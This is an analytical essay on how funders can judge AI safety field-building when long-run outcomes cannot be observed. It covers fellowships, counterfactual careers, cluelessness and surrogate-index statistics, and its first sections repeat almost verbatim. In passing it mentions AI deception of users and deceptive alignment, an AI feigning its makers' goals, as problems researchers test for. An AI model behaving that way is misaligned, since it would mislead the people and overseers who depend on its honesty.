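# Evaluating field-building in AI safety and governance when long-run feedback is scarce

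## What field-building is and why funders invest in it

Field-building is work meant to increase the number, skill or organisation of people working on a problem. Direct work is research, policy or engineering aimed at the problem itself. In AI safety and governance, the problem is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause a catastrophe. Technical researchers try to make these systems do what their makers intend, and governance specialists work on the laws, standards and agreements that bind the companies building them. For example, a researcher who tests whether a language model deceives its users is doing direct work, while the people who ran the summer programme where she learned to do this were field-building. Some funders call field-building "capacity-building", the term Asya Bergal (2026) uses in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* for her team's grants at Coefficient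 Giving, the largest funder of AI safety.

Research and field-building overlap in practice. A professor who publishes on AI safety and supervises a dozen students does both, as does a research fellowship that trains researchers and produces papers. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, also counts podcasts, managing researchers and grantmaking as field-building.

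### The main kinds of programme

- University groups recruit students, usually through reading groups and retreats. Harvard has one, the AI Safety Student Team.
- Courses teach the basic arguments and research. BlueDot Impact, which started in 2021 and has a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people.
- Research fellowships pair a newcomer with an experienced researcher. MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) offers 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. It has put 446 fellows through in four years, and about three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.
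- Policy fellowships do the same for people who want policy jobs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy runs one that lasts three months, and a single round drew thousands of applications.
- Workshops and conferences put newcomers in a room with professionals, or put rival camps in a room with each other. The Curve is a conference of the latter sort.
- Shared offices give researchers desks and neighbours. Constellation, in Berkeley, hosts several AI safety organisations and runs fellowships of its own.

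People tend to pass through several of these in turn, and the sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs makes up the talent pipeline. Adam Kaufman, whom Bergal interviewed, joined a reading group run by Harvard students and met the head of the lab Redwood Research at one of their retreats. He then applied to MATS, spent his fellowship at Redwood and now works there. Bergal admits to some cherry-picking in choosing her stories, but Kaufman's still shows how successes can be overcounted. He can be listed as a success of the student group, the retreat and MATS, so a funder who adds up the lists would count his career three times.

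### What the largest funder spends

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures. According to Bergal in March 2026, its capacity-building team had 11 people, a third of all its staff who make AI grants, and gave over $150 million in 2025. The team now works mostly on AI.

Newer totals combine field-building with other work. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from around the end of August 2026, gives combined totals for technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and, on current course, more than $1 billion for 2026. If the 2025 total includes all of Bergal's $150 million, field-building made up a little over two fifths of it.

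Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking has grown abruptly. In March its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. By May its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* projected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures' money that year. In August alone the foundation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Larger sums and shorter investigations make it more important to know what earlier grants did.

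When Coefficient Giving started funding AI safety in 2015, the field was tiny and short of both people and strategic clarity, so it mainly funded talent pipelines and young research centres and left them free to explore. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project run by students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The project became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. On the governance side, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* also lists scholarships and support for career advice among its grants. Funding people makes some sense when a funder is unsure which research will matter, because people can change topic later, unlike a finished project.

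More recent reasons concern money and hiring. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors and argues that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. 80,000 Hours points to job openings that draw hundreds of applicants but still go unfilled, because few applicants have what employers want and the second-best candidate is often well behind the best.

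### The multiplier argument

The standard case for preferring field-building to direct work is the multiplier argument. Bergal gives it in what she calls its naive form. With invented durations added, it runs like this:

1. A person worried about AI risk has three months to spend.
2. She can spend them on direct work, which yields three months of direct work.
3. Or she can spend them persuading an equally able friend to do direct work for the rest of his career, say 20 years.
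4. If she succeeds, three months of her time have bought 20 years of his, so persuading him was the better choice.

Success isn't certain and the friend may not be her equal, so it helps to write the comparison down. Let *v* be the value of a year of her own direct work and *t* the years of it she gives up. Let *w* be the value of a year of the friend's work, over and above whatever good he would have done in another job, and *T* the number of years he stays. Let *p* be the amount by which her effort raises the chance that he joins at all. Field-building wins when

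*p* × *w* × *T* > *v* × *t*

If *w* equals *v*, *t* is a quarter of a year and *T* is 20 years, *p* only has to exceed 1 in 80. I suspect most of the argument's appeal comes from how low that threshold is.

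## What field-building is and why funders invest in it

Field-building aims to increase the number, skill or organisation of people working on a problem. Direct work is research, policy or engineering aimed at the problem itself. In AI safety and governance, the problem is the risk that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe. Technical researchers try to make these systems do what their makers intend, and governance specialists work on the laws, standards and agreements that bind the companies building them. A researcher who tests whether a language model deceives its users is doing direct work, while the people who ran the summer programme where she learned to do it were field-building. Some funders say "capacity-building" instead, as Asya Bergal (2026) does in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* when describing the grants her team makes at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder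 of AI safety.

Research and field-building overlap in practice. A professor who publishes on AI safety and supervises a dozen students does both, and a research fellowship produces both papers and researchers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from a career-advice charity, also counts podcasts, managing researchers and grantmaking as field-building.

### The main kinds of programme

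- University groups recruit students, usually through reading groups and retreats. Harvard has one, the AI Safety Student Team.
- Courses teach the basic arguments and research. BlueDot Impact, which started in 2021 and has a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people.
- Research fellowships pair a newcomer with an experienced researcher. MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) offers 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. It has put 446 fellows through in four years, and about three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.
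- Policy fellowships do the same for people who want policy jobs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy runs one that lasts three months, and a single round drew thousands of applications.
- Workshops and conferences put newcomers in a room with professionals, or rival camps in a room with each other. The Curve, a conference on AI, does the latter.
- Shared offices give researchers desks and neighbours. Constellation, in Berkeley, hosts several AI safety organisations and runs fellowships of its own.

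People tend to pass through several of these in turn, and the sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs is the talent pipeline. Adam Kaufman, whom Bergal interviewed, joined a reading group run by Harvard students, met the head of the lab Redwood Research at a retreat, applied to MATS, spent his fellowship at Redwood and now works there. Bergal admits to some cherry-picking in her choice of stories, but Kaufman's shows how a funder can overcount successes. The student group, the retreat and MATS can each list him as a success, so a funder who adds up their lists will count him three times.

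### What the largest funder spends

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and its largest source of money is the foundation Good Ventures. In March 2026, Bergal said that its capacity-building team had 11 people, made up a third of the organization's AI grantmaking capacity, and gave over $150 million in 2025. The team works mostly on AI.

Newer totals combine field-building with other work. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from around the end of August 2026, reports combined totals for technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and, on current course, more than $1 billion for 2026. If the 2025 total includes all of Bergal's $150 million, field-building accounted for about 43% of it.

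The growth has been abrupt. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. By May, the foundation's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* projected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures' money in 2026. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Because more money is going out with less checking beforehand, knowing what earlier grants did matters more than it used to.

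Coefficient Giving has favoured talent pipelines since it started funding AI safety in 2015. The field was then tiny and lacked both people and strategic clarity, so the foundation paid mainly for pipelines and young research centres and left them free to explore. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. That project became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. On governance, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* also lists scholarships and support for career advice. This approach makes some sense for a funder unsure which research will matter, since people, unlike finished projects, can change topic later.

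More recent reasons concern money and hiring. Coefficient Giving is planning for a wave of new donors and argues that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. 80,000 Hours points to job openings that draw hundreds of applicants but are still hard to fill, because few applicants have what employers want and the second-best candidate is often much weaker than the best.

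### The multiplier argument

The standard case for preferring field-building to direct work is the multiplier argument. Bergal gives it in what she calls its naive form. With invented durations added, it runs like this:

1. A person worried about AI risk has three months to spend.
2. She can spend them on direct work, which yields three months of direct work.
3. Or she can spend them persuading an equally able friend to do direct work for the rest of his career, say 20 years.
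4. If she succeeds, three months of her time have bought 20 years of his, so persuading him was the better choice.

Success isn't certain and the friend may not be her equal, so it helps to write the comparison down. Let *v* be the value of a year of her own direct work and *t* the years of it she gives up. Let *w* be the value of a year of the friend's work, over and above whatever good he would have done in another job, and *T* the number of years he stays. Let *p* be the amount by which her effort raises the chance that he joins at all. Field-building wins when

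*p* × *w* × *T* > *v* × *t*

With *w* equal to *v*, *t* at a quarter of a year and *T* at 20, *p* only has to exceed 1 in 80. Much of the argument's appeal comes from this low threshold, but the threshold can rise quickly. If her own work is worth ten times his, *p* has to exceed 1 in 8. If it's also true that only the next five years count, because transformative AI (AI that remakes society on the scale of an industrial revolution) arrives by then, *p* has to exceed 1 in 2. And if the recruit would do more harm than good, *w* is negative and no *p* is high enough.

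The argument therefore depends on how valuable one's own direct work would be and how easily one can persuade equally able people to join. Bergal says she has no rigorous method for comparing the value of direct work with that of field-building. Her intuition is that many of the marginal hires at places like Redwood, the evaluation group METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found a field-building organisation, or join one early, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her he didn't know how many of them had that ability, though he thought those who did should strongly consider it. The claim has to be about marginal hires, because if everyone recruited and nobody did research, there would be no direct work to multiply.

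Bergal offers more evidence on persuasion, mainly two surveys in which people working on catastrophic risks named what had shaped their careers. Their recollections of what mattered are only indirect evidence of *p*, which is a change in probability. Bergal is also arguing for her own team's work, and 80,000 Hours, which makes much the same argument, is one of the team's grantees.

### Careers caused and careers brought forward

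What *p* measures for one friend, evaluators call the counterfactual effect when they ask about a whole programme: the difference between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it. Suppose 100 people take a fellowship and 80 of them enter the field. If 70 would have entered anyway, the fellowship added 10. Say it cost $2 million. That comes to $25,000 for each participant now in the field and $200,000 for each one it added, so a funder who divides by 80 will think the programme eight times as cheap as it is. (All of these numbers are invented.)

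Published figures are usually of the first kind. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, which corresponds to the 80 in the example, but it doesn't estimate how many would have done so without the program, which corresponds to the 70. That number may be high, because MATS admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, according to Coefficient Giving, and people who are accepted could probably have entered the field another way.

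80,000 Hours tries to estimate how many AI safety careers exist because of BlueDot Impact. Nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now hold full-time AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, which would be a lot for a staff of seven. Unlike the count of people in jobs, the 10% is an assumption, and changing it to 2% or 30% would change the estimate to about 20 or 300 careers.

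A programme can also help people who would have entered the field anyway to get there sooner. Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have ended up in governance regardless, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. His colleague Catherine Brewer guessed that having friends at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously sped her up by about six months.

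The value of an earlier start relative to an added career depends on how long the work will matter. In the invented fellowship, suppose every career lasts 20 years and the 70 people who would have entered anyway start one year earlier because of it. The 10 added careers then supply 200 years of work and the earlier starts add 70, for a total of 270. Crediting the fellowship with all 80 careers would give 1,600. If only the next five years matter, the added careers supply only 50 years of work, while the earlier starts still supply 70. A funder who expects transformative AI soon should therefore care more about getting people started sooner than about persuading more people to enter. Most of the benefit would then come from people like Hazell, who are left out of a count of careers caused.

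### From programme to lower risk

Years of work are still only a means. A theory of change is the stated chain of causes by which a programme's backers expect it to reach its final goal, and for field-building in AI safety the chain has five links:

programme → careers → research or policy output → adoption by developers and governments → lower risk

Apollo Research illustrates the early part of this chain. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate and took part in MATS in early 2023. He decided that deceptive alignment (an AI system feigning its makers' goals) was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo to build them. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS. But Apollo's founding makes a catastrophe less likely only if AI companies run such tests, the results change what they build or release, and those changes reduce the risk.

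Reports to donors tend to cover what a grantee did or produced and leave out what changed as a result. Jack Lewars, in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, describes a grantee that presented 20 policy recommendations as its success and conceded, when pressed, that only a fifth of them had led to even partial action. Lewars separates activities (writing briefs), outputs (the number of briefs) and outcomes (a bill that passes). He wants donors to agree on outcomes in writing before they pay, have the grantee put a probability on each, and score them once a year. He sells advice to large donors, so he stands to gain from this remedy, but his distinction between activities, outputs and outcomes is sound. His scheme measures whether a policy is adopted, but not whether it does any good. He concedes that a law can have unintended consequences and that it isn't obvious what good AI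 regulation would look like. Future Matters, a Berlin think tank he cites, found that 13 of 22 major donors couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything.

A proxy is something measurable now that is used in place of a final outcome that can't yet be measured. One proposal is to track how many people work in the field and how good they and their output are, and to treat growth in both as a proxy for progress towards lower risk. The Center for AI Safety's quality-adjusted research year, for instance, combines size and quality in one unit. 80,000 Hours uses the same idea less formally when it cites the field's growth since 2017, its papers at major conferences and the new government institutes as evidence that field-building works.

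The clearest statement of the proposal comes from philanthropy at large. *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026), written for Bridgespan, a consultancy to foundations, advises funders to treat changes in a field as intermediate outcomes on the way to a long-term goal. It suggests tracking, among other things, the field's knowledge base, main actors, shared agenda, infrastructure and resources. Some charities already take a similar approach. Wild Animal Initiative, which is trying to establish an academic field of wild animal welfare, tracks a range of field-growth metrics and indicators of its own causal role. In *What would make you know it's not working?*, the charity says it invests more in monitoring for failure at field-building than for any other kind of failure.

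Nothmann and colleagues' main case is early mathematics teaching in the United States. Between 2011 and 2023 the Heising-Simons Foundation made 194 grants, worth about $107 million, to build up research and practice in early maths. Prominent journals published 50 papers on the subject in the five years before 2012 and 304 from 2018 to 2022. Of the grantees who answered a survey, 79% agreed that the subject had become a higher research priority. Over roughly the same period fourth-grade maths scores stayed flat or fell, with a sharp drop after COVID-19.

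Leaders in the field regard the growth as groundwork for better scores later, and since Nothmann and colleagues expect results over decades, the flat scores don't refute them. The evidence for growth does come from people connected to the foundation, since a research network it launched counted the papers and its grantees filled in the survey. The larger problem is that the figures would be the same if the field had grown sixfold and children had learned nothing extra. Early maths at least has a test that pupils sit regularly, so someone can check again in ten years, but no such test exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

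## Why effects on the long-run future cannot be observed directly

Four obstacles keep a funder from checking her grants against the risk of catastrophe itself, and people tend to run them together when they complain about poor feedback:

- Delay: the final outcome, which is what the funder ultimately cares about, may come decades after the grant.
- A single history: the world has a catastrophe or it doesn't, and nobody can run events again without the grant.
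- Tiny changes in probability: any one programme shifts the chance of catastrophe by very little.
- Unforeseen effects of unknown sign: a programme also does things that nobody planned, and these could outweigh the intended effect in either direction.

It's worth keeping them apart because waiting cures only the delay.

### What one outcome can show

Even if a funder could learn the outcome without delay, it would be weak evidence of whether a programme had slightly reduced the risk of catastrophe. Consider a programme that, if it works, cuts the chance of a catastrophe next week from 10% to 9.9%. The probability of no catastrophe is then 0.901 if the programme worked and 0.900 if it did nothing, a ratio of about 1.001 to 1. If the funder was 50% confident beforehand that the programme had worked, a week without a catastrophe should raise her confidence to only 50.03%. A catastrophe should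 lower it to only 49.7%.

Even an experimenter who could rerun history would need about 1.4 million histories with the programme and 1.4 million without it to detect its effect by the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). If the programme had halved the risk from 10% to 5%, she would need about 430 of each.

With only one history to observe, even a large effect on risk is hard to detect. If the world had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe without the programme, that outcome becomes only 1.06 times as likely if the programme halves the risk, and 1.11 times as likely if it eliminates the risk. Avoiding catastrophe is strong evidence that the programme worked only if the risk was high and the programme removed most of it. Cutting the risk from 90% to 10% would make avoiding catastrophe nine times as likely, but no single course or fellowship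 could plausibly do that.

Evaluators of ordinary programmes cannot observe what would have happened to a trainee without the training, so they compare a large group of trainees with similar people who missed out. Nobody can do this for catastrophes, because there is only one world. Alan Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that even the idea of comparing the consequences of two actions is less clear than it sounds. He argues that it makes no sense on one reading and presupposes something startling about counterfactuals on another. A funder can avoid some of this difficulty by using probabilities instead of definite alternative histories, but then she needs to know the probabilities.

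### How small the changes might be

Nobody has measured how much a field-building programme changes the probability of catastrophe, so the available figures are calculated from guesses. For example, a contributor to the forum thread *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* estimates the value of a year of research by the average MATS fellow. They assume that 3,000 person-years of work have so far solved 1% of the problem of making a superintelligent AI pursue human values, and that solving it is half of what humanity needs to avoid disaster. One more year is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 1/3,000, or about 1.7 in a million. The contributor calls the estimate terrible but better than nothing.

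In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a far lower figure for how much spending $1 million on preventing human extinction and similar disasters would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on preventing such disasters for that whole period, it could raise this chance by at least one percentage point. He estimates that $1 million pays ten people for a year, and their share of the total labour gives an increase of 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney intends this as a lower bound, and he mentions another estimate that implies 1 in 10 million.

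Per person-year, the forum figure is about 800 million times Tarsney's. No outcome could show which figure is closer to the truth. Even on the higher figure, the absence of a catastrophe favours the hypothesis that the intervention worked over the hypothesis that it did nothing by only 1.000002 to 1.

### Effects that nobody foresaw

The examples so far assume that a programme either works or does nothing, but it could also have effects that nobody intended. The best-known version of this worry is in James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), which attacks the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, Lenman argues that acts that affect which people come to exist plausibly have massive and inscrutable effects. He adds that many important acts are of this kind and that a great many trivial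 acts lead to them, and concludes that foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other travellers by a few seconds, which changes when some couples conceive and so which children they have, and everything those children do is then a result of the help. Greaves points out that such effects change more lives with each generation. The good and bad effects also don't cancel closely enough to be ignored. If 10,000 independent effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, the net result is typically on the order of 100 times the size of a single effect, in either direction. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% sure that helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

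She answers that people can still act on expected value, the average of possible results weighted by their probabilities. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so they cancel out when comparing the two choices.

This answer relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. The principle has a known flaw, which is that the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. If someone knows nothing about the colour of a book, the principle gives "red" a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when the options are ten colours. Greaves still thinks that some restricted version must be true, because the statistical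 analysis of medical trials also depends on one.

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness. In what she calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects would be systematically better than the other's, reasons to think they would be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out malaria bednets. Evaluators count the deaths it prevents among young children. But preventing those deaths also affects the size of the population, and the arguments that this is good and that it is bad aren't symmetric, so they don't cancel. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

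Field-building involves both kinds. A student retreat changes who meets whom and eventually who is born, and a funder can ignore that for the reason Greaves gives. But the funder can't ignore the possibility that a fellowship trains people who later speed up the development of dangerous systems. She hopes the fellows will find flaws in AI systems before companies release them, and both effects would be systematic tendencies. She might think the net effect lies between a 0.1 percentage point cut in risk and a 0.05 percentage point rise, and have no good reason to pick a number in that range.

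Greaves explores the idea that such a funder should hold many probability estimates at once, some favouring the grant and some not. On the version she finds most promising, it is then indeterminate whether the funder is permitted to make it.

*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) offers a more hopeful, statistical reply to Lenman. It argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow them. This argument is most convincing when someone has seen how a pattern usually turns out, which nobody has for field-building against a global catastrophe.

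Complex cluelessness also affects many decisions besides field-building. Greaves finds the same structure in decisions about going to war, choosing a degree or having children. Most people make those decisions without much distress, so she doubts that the phenomenon is as deep as it feels. The bednet charity has the problem too, but even if a funder sets the uncertain effects aside, bednets still prevent children's deaths, which evaluators can estimate from fairly solid data. Field-building still places people in jobs and produces papers, but a safety funder values those mainly for what they might prevent.

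### Whether a good effect would last

Even if a programme helps to prevent a catastrophe, the benefit could fade. Tarsney examines a challenge to longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. The challenge is that our ability to influence the future predictably may shrink faster than the future's importance grows. He attributes this more to ignorance than to lack of power, since someone who knew the true chances of every outcome could surely find some way to improve the far future, such as writing a very persuasive book.

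Tarsney models attempts to put the world into a lasting good state when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. He asks when spending $1 million this way does more good than spending it on public health in poor countries. Using figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, he estimates that the health spending would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life.

Fading enters through "exogenous nullifying events", which wipe out the difference that the money made. If humanity survives because of a grant and destroys itself 5,000 years later anyway, the grant stops mattering at that point. It would also stop mattering once another intelligent species arose that would have replaced humanity had humanity died out. Let *r* be the yearly rate of such events, *p* the amount by which the grant raises the chance of survival, and *v* the value of each year of survival. The chance that no such event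 has happened by year *t* is e^(−*rt*). If humanity stays on Earth, adding up all the years gives roughly

expected value = *p* × *v* ÷ *r*

With *p* at 2 in 100 trillion and *v* at 6 billion years of healthy life, *p* × *v* is only 0.00012 a year. To match the health programme's 10,000, the effect has to last more than 80 million years on average. Tarsney's other assumptions give very different answers:

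| Assumptions | The grant wins if *r* is below | Average gap between nullifying events |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth, *p* is 2 in 100 trillion | 0.000000012 a year | about 83 million years |
| Humanity settles other stars, same *p* | 0.000135 a year | about 7,400 years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, *p* is 1 in 10 billion, each year is worth 100 times as much | 0.006 a year | about 170 years |

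Settling the stars helps so much because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time.

Allowing for uncertainty about these inputs strengthens the longtermist case further. Tarsney calculates that the grant is worth at least 47 times the health programme if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is at most one in a million. But this argument relies on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and Tarsney thinks there are reasonable grounds to worry about that. He concludes that the challenge is serious but not fatal.

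Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), answer the worry that effects fade by pointing to states of the world that tend to last for a very long time once they begin, extinction being the clearest example. In Tarsney's terms, *r* is low for such states. He suspects *r* is higher for reforms of institutions or values, because later generations can undo them, or bring them about anyway if the first attempt fails.

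This debate affects how much preventing a catastrophe is worth, but has little bearing on whether a programme helped to prevent one. Tarsney's model starts a thousand years from now, and his *p* already includes anything a fellowship might do for humanity's survival before then. A funder who only wants to protect people alive today can skip the debate. Even if a state lasted for ever, that would not show which grants had brought it about.

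Tarsney's idea does apply to the field itself, which isn't a lasting state. Researchers leave, and if the field would have doubled in two years anyway, doubling it today brings that growth forward by two years. This is the distinction between causing a career and bringing one forward, applied to a whole field.

### If the decisive events come soon

The decisive events in AI safety could come within years, which would shorten the delay but not necessarily remove the other difficulties. If transformative AI arrives by 2031, someone making grants today may well see how things turn out.

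She will still see only one outcome, though. In the example above, she learned it within a week, and the ratio was only 1.001 to 1. Each programme might matter more if the field is small and time is short, but a cut in risk ten times as large, from 10% to 9%, gives a ratio of only 1.011 to 1. Some unforeseen effects would have less time to build up before the decisive events, but the most worrying one, that newly trained researchers speed up AI development, could happen within the same few years. If all went well, she still couldn't tell whether the programme had helped or had done harm that turned out not to matter.

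Short timescales also make feedback on the final outcome less useful. Funders want that feedback so they can make better grants later, but after a catastrophe, or after the danger has passed, there may be no more grants to make. They learn sooner about early outcomes, such as who took which jobs and which companies adopted which tests. These can substitute for the final outcome only if they meet the statistical conditions for a surrogate.

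### Whether long-term projects can have a charity evaluator

The forum thread with the MATS estimate began with the question of why longtermist projects have no equivalent of GiveWell. One donor said this was a reason they hadn't moved any donations to such projects. Another contributor thought the obvious explanation was that there are no concrete feedback loops, so nobody can say objectively how much a charity has reduced existential risk. On this view, when grantmakers say "just trust us", they mean that donors can't do better than judge people's track records and reasoning.

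A biosecurity researcher replied that the sceptic's claim was much too strong, because projects have earlier steps that do give feedback. The researcher's own project aims to identify future pandemics sooner, and the researcher can already test how well it recognises known pathogens in sequencing data. The sceptic conceded part of the point but listed three other things one would need to know, none of which anyone can check soon: how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known pathogen, how much early identification would reduce the risk, and how likely such a pandemic is this century.

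An evaluator can compare projects using only the early links in the chain from a project to its long-run effects if the later links are the same, as with two fellowships that send people into similar research jobs. To compare a fellowship with a lobbying campaign, she also needs estimates for the later links.

The contributor who valued the MATS year tried a comparison of that sort. They gave a campaign for a law on training frontier AI systems a 4% chance of success, and estimated that the law would cut risk by one percentage point. The campaign would then reduce risk by an expected 400 in a million, about 240 times as much as the MATS year. But they added that the law might instead raise risk by five percentage points if it set up a regulator that the industry then captured. On that assumption, the campaign would raise risk by an expected 2,000 in a million. Such estimates help people find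 where they disagree, but the sceptic still seems right that a final score would mislead donors who don't know the field well.

Other reasons in the thread were practical. One contributor suggested that evaluators work best in these conditions:

- The charities have a track record.
- They do much the same thing for several years.
- Their field doesn't change too quickly.
- The best of them could use money that they wouldn't otherwise get.

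MATS meets the first condition and perhaps the second, but AI safety as a field fails the third. On the fourth, the contributor guessed that at least the top fifth of longtermist organisations would get funding anyway, so an evaluator would have little influence on whether they are funded. That guess will be less plausible if the many new donors Coefficient Giving expects do arrive, because they will need advice.

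Contributors also mentioned that people in a small, friendly field avoid candid criticism and that few able people want the job of evaluating. Larks, who reviewed AI safety charities for many years, found the work somewhat painful and never knew how many people it helped. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, does evaluate work on climate change and nuclear risk. Its staff consider this work less uncertain than the hardest longtermist projects.

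Economists estimate the effects of programmes for a living, but Ilan Noy and Shakked Noy (2022) argue in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics* that their profession's norms keep them from working on longtermist questions. Journals often judge an empirical paper by how cleanly it isolates a cause rather than by how much the question matters, a preference that Noy and Noy, following the economist George Akerlof, call hardness bias. Causes are easiest to isolate with narrow policies and large datasets, most of which go back only to the 1980s or 1990s. Interviews, case studies and focus groups are accepted only as supporting evidence. Careers depend heavily on publishing in five journals, so economists have little reason to take up questions that don't suit the preferred methods, and Noy and Noy think most longtermist questions don't.

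Noy and Noy accept that there are good reasons for the norms and want the profession to relax them only at the margin. If it did, more economists might work on case histories and expert surveys, which provide much of the available evidence on the later links, but they still wouldn't have a second history to compare with this one. Hardness bias also doesn't explain any shortage of good studies on the early links. Whether a fellowship changes people's careers is a narrow causal question that economists with a strong preference for hard methods should find attractive, because a popular fellowship has plenty of rejected applicants to compare with its fellows.

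## Theory of proxies: when a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term outcome

Doctors often have to judge a treatment before they can see whether patients live longer, so they look at something that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour. Statisticians call an early measure a surrogate if the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome passes through it, because they can then infer the effect on the outcome from the effect on the measure. A funder who tracks the size and quality of a field needs something similar to be true of those measures.

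### Prentice's condition

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard condition for a surrogate in 1989. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) states it as the requirement that the long-term outcome be independent of the treatment, given the surrogate. For example, if tumour size is a surrogate for survival, then once we know the size of a patient's tumour after treatment, knowing whether she had surgery does not help us predict her survival.

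Let *A* be 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for people who don't. Let *S* be the short-term measure, *Y* the long-term outcome and *X* any facts about people from before the treatment, such as their age. The condition is

*A* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

A measure can predict the outcome well and still fail this condition. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a surrogate can predict which patients survive even when a treatment that improves the surrogate doesn't improve survival correspondingly. One reason is that the treatment may also affect survival directly, for instance by being toxic. In an example from Athey and colleagues, smaller classes raise test scores, and pupils with higher scores earn more as adults, but smaller classes also seem to improve skills the tests don't measure. Two pupils with the same score can therefore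 have different prospects if their classes differ in size.

The condition can fail even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, use the example of a streaming service. Subscribers with a lot of free time watch more now and are also less likely to cancel later. An analyst who ignores free time will overestimate how much getting people to watch more helps keep them subscribed.

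### How the surrogate index works

Few single measures meet Prentice's condition, so Athey and colleagues combine several, in the hope that together they cover all the routes from treatment to outcome. Their method has two steps:

1. Find an older sample in which both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome are on record. Use it to estimate the average outcome for people with given short-term results, *h*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]. This function is the surrogate index. In the simplest version it is the prediction from an ordinary regression.
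2. In a new experiment, where only the short-term results are in, calculate *h* for every participant. The difference between the average for treated people and the average for untreated people is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose a fellowship picks its fellows by lottery from a pool of good applicants. The funder wants to know how much it raises the share of people working in the field after five years, but only one year has passed. Among an older group of applicants, 60% of those who had a job in the field after one year were working in it after five, compared with 10% of those who had no such job. In the new round, 70% of fellows and 50% of the other applicants have a job in the field after one year. The average index is 0.45 for the fellows and 0.35 for the others, so the funder estimates an effect of 10 percentage points, four years early. (All of these numbers are invented.)

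Athey and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold, along with some technical conditions:

- Unconfounded treatment: *A* ⊥ (*S*(0), *S*(1), *Y*(0), *Y*(1)) | *X* in the new experiment. Here *S*(1) and *Y*(1) are a person's results with the treatment, and *S*(0) and *Y*(0) are the results without it. The lottery guarantees this. If the fellowship had picked the strongest applicants instead, they would probably have done better anyway.
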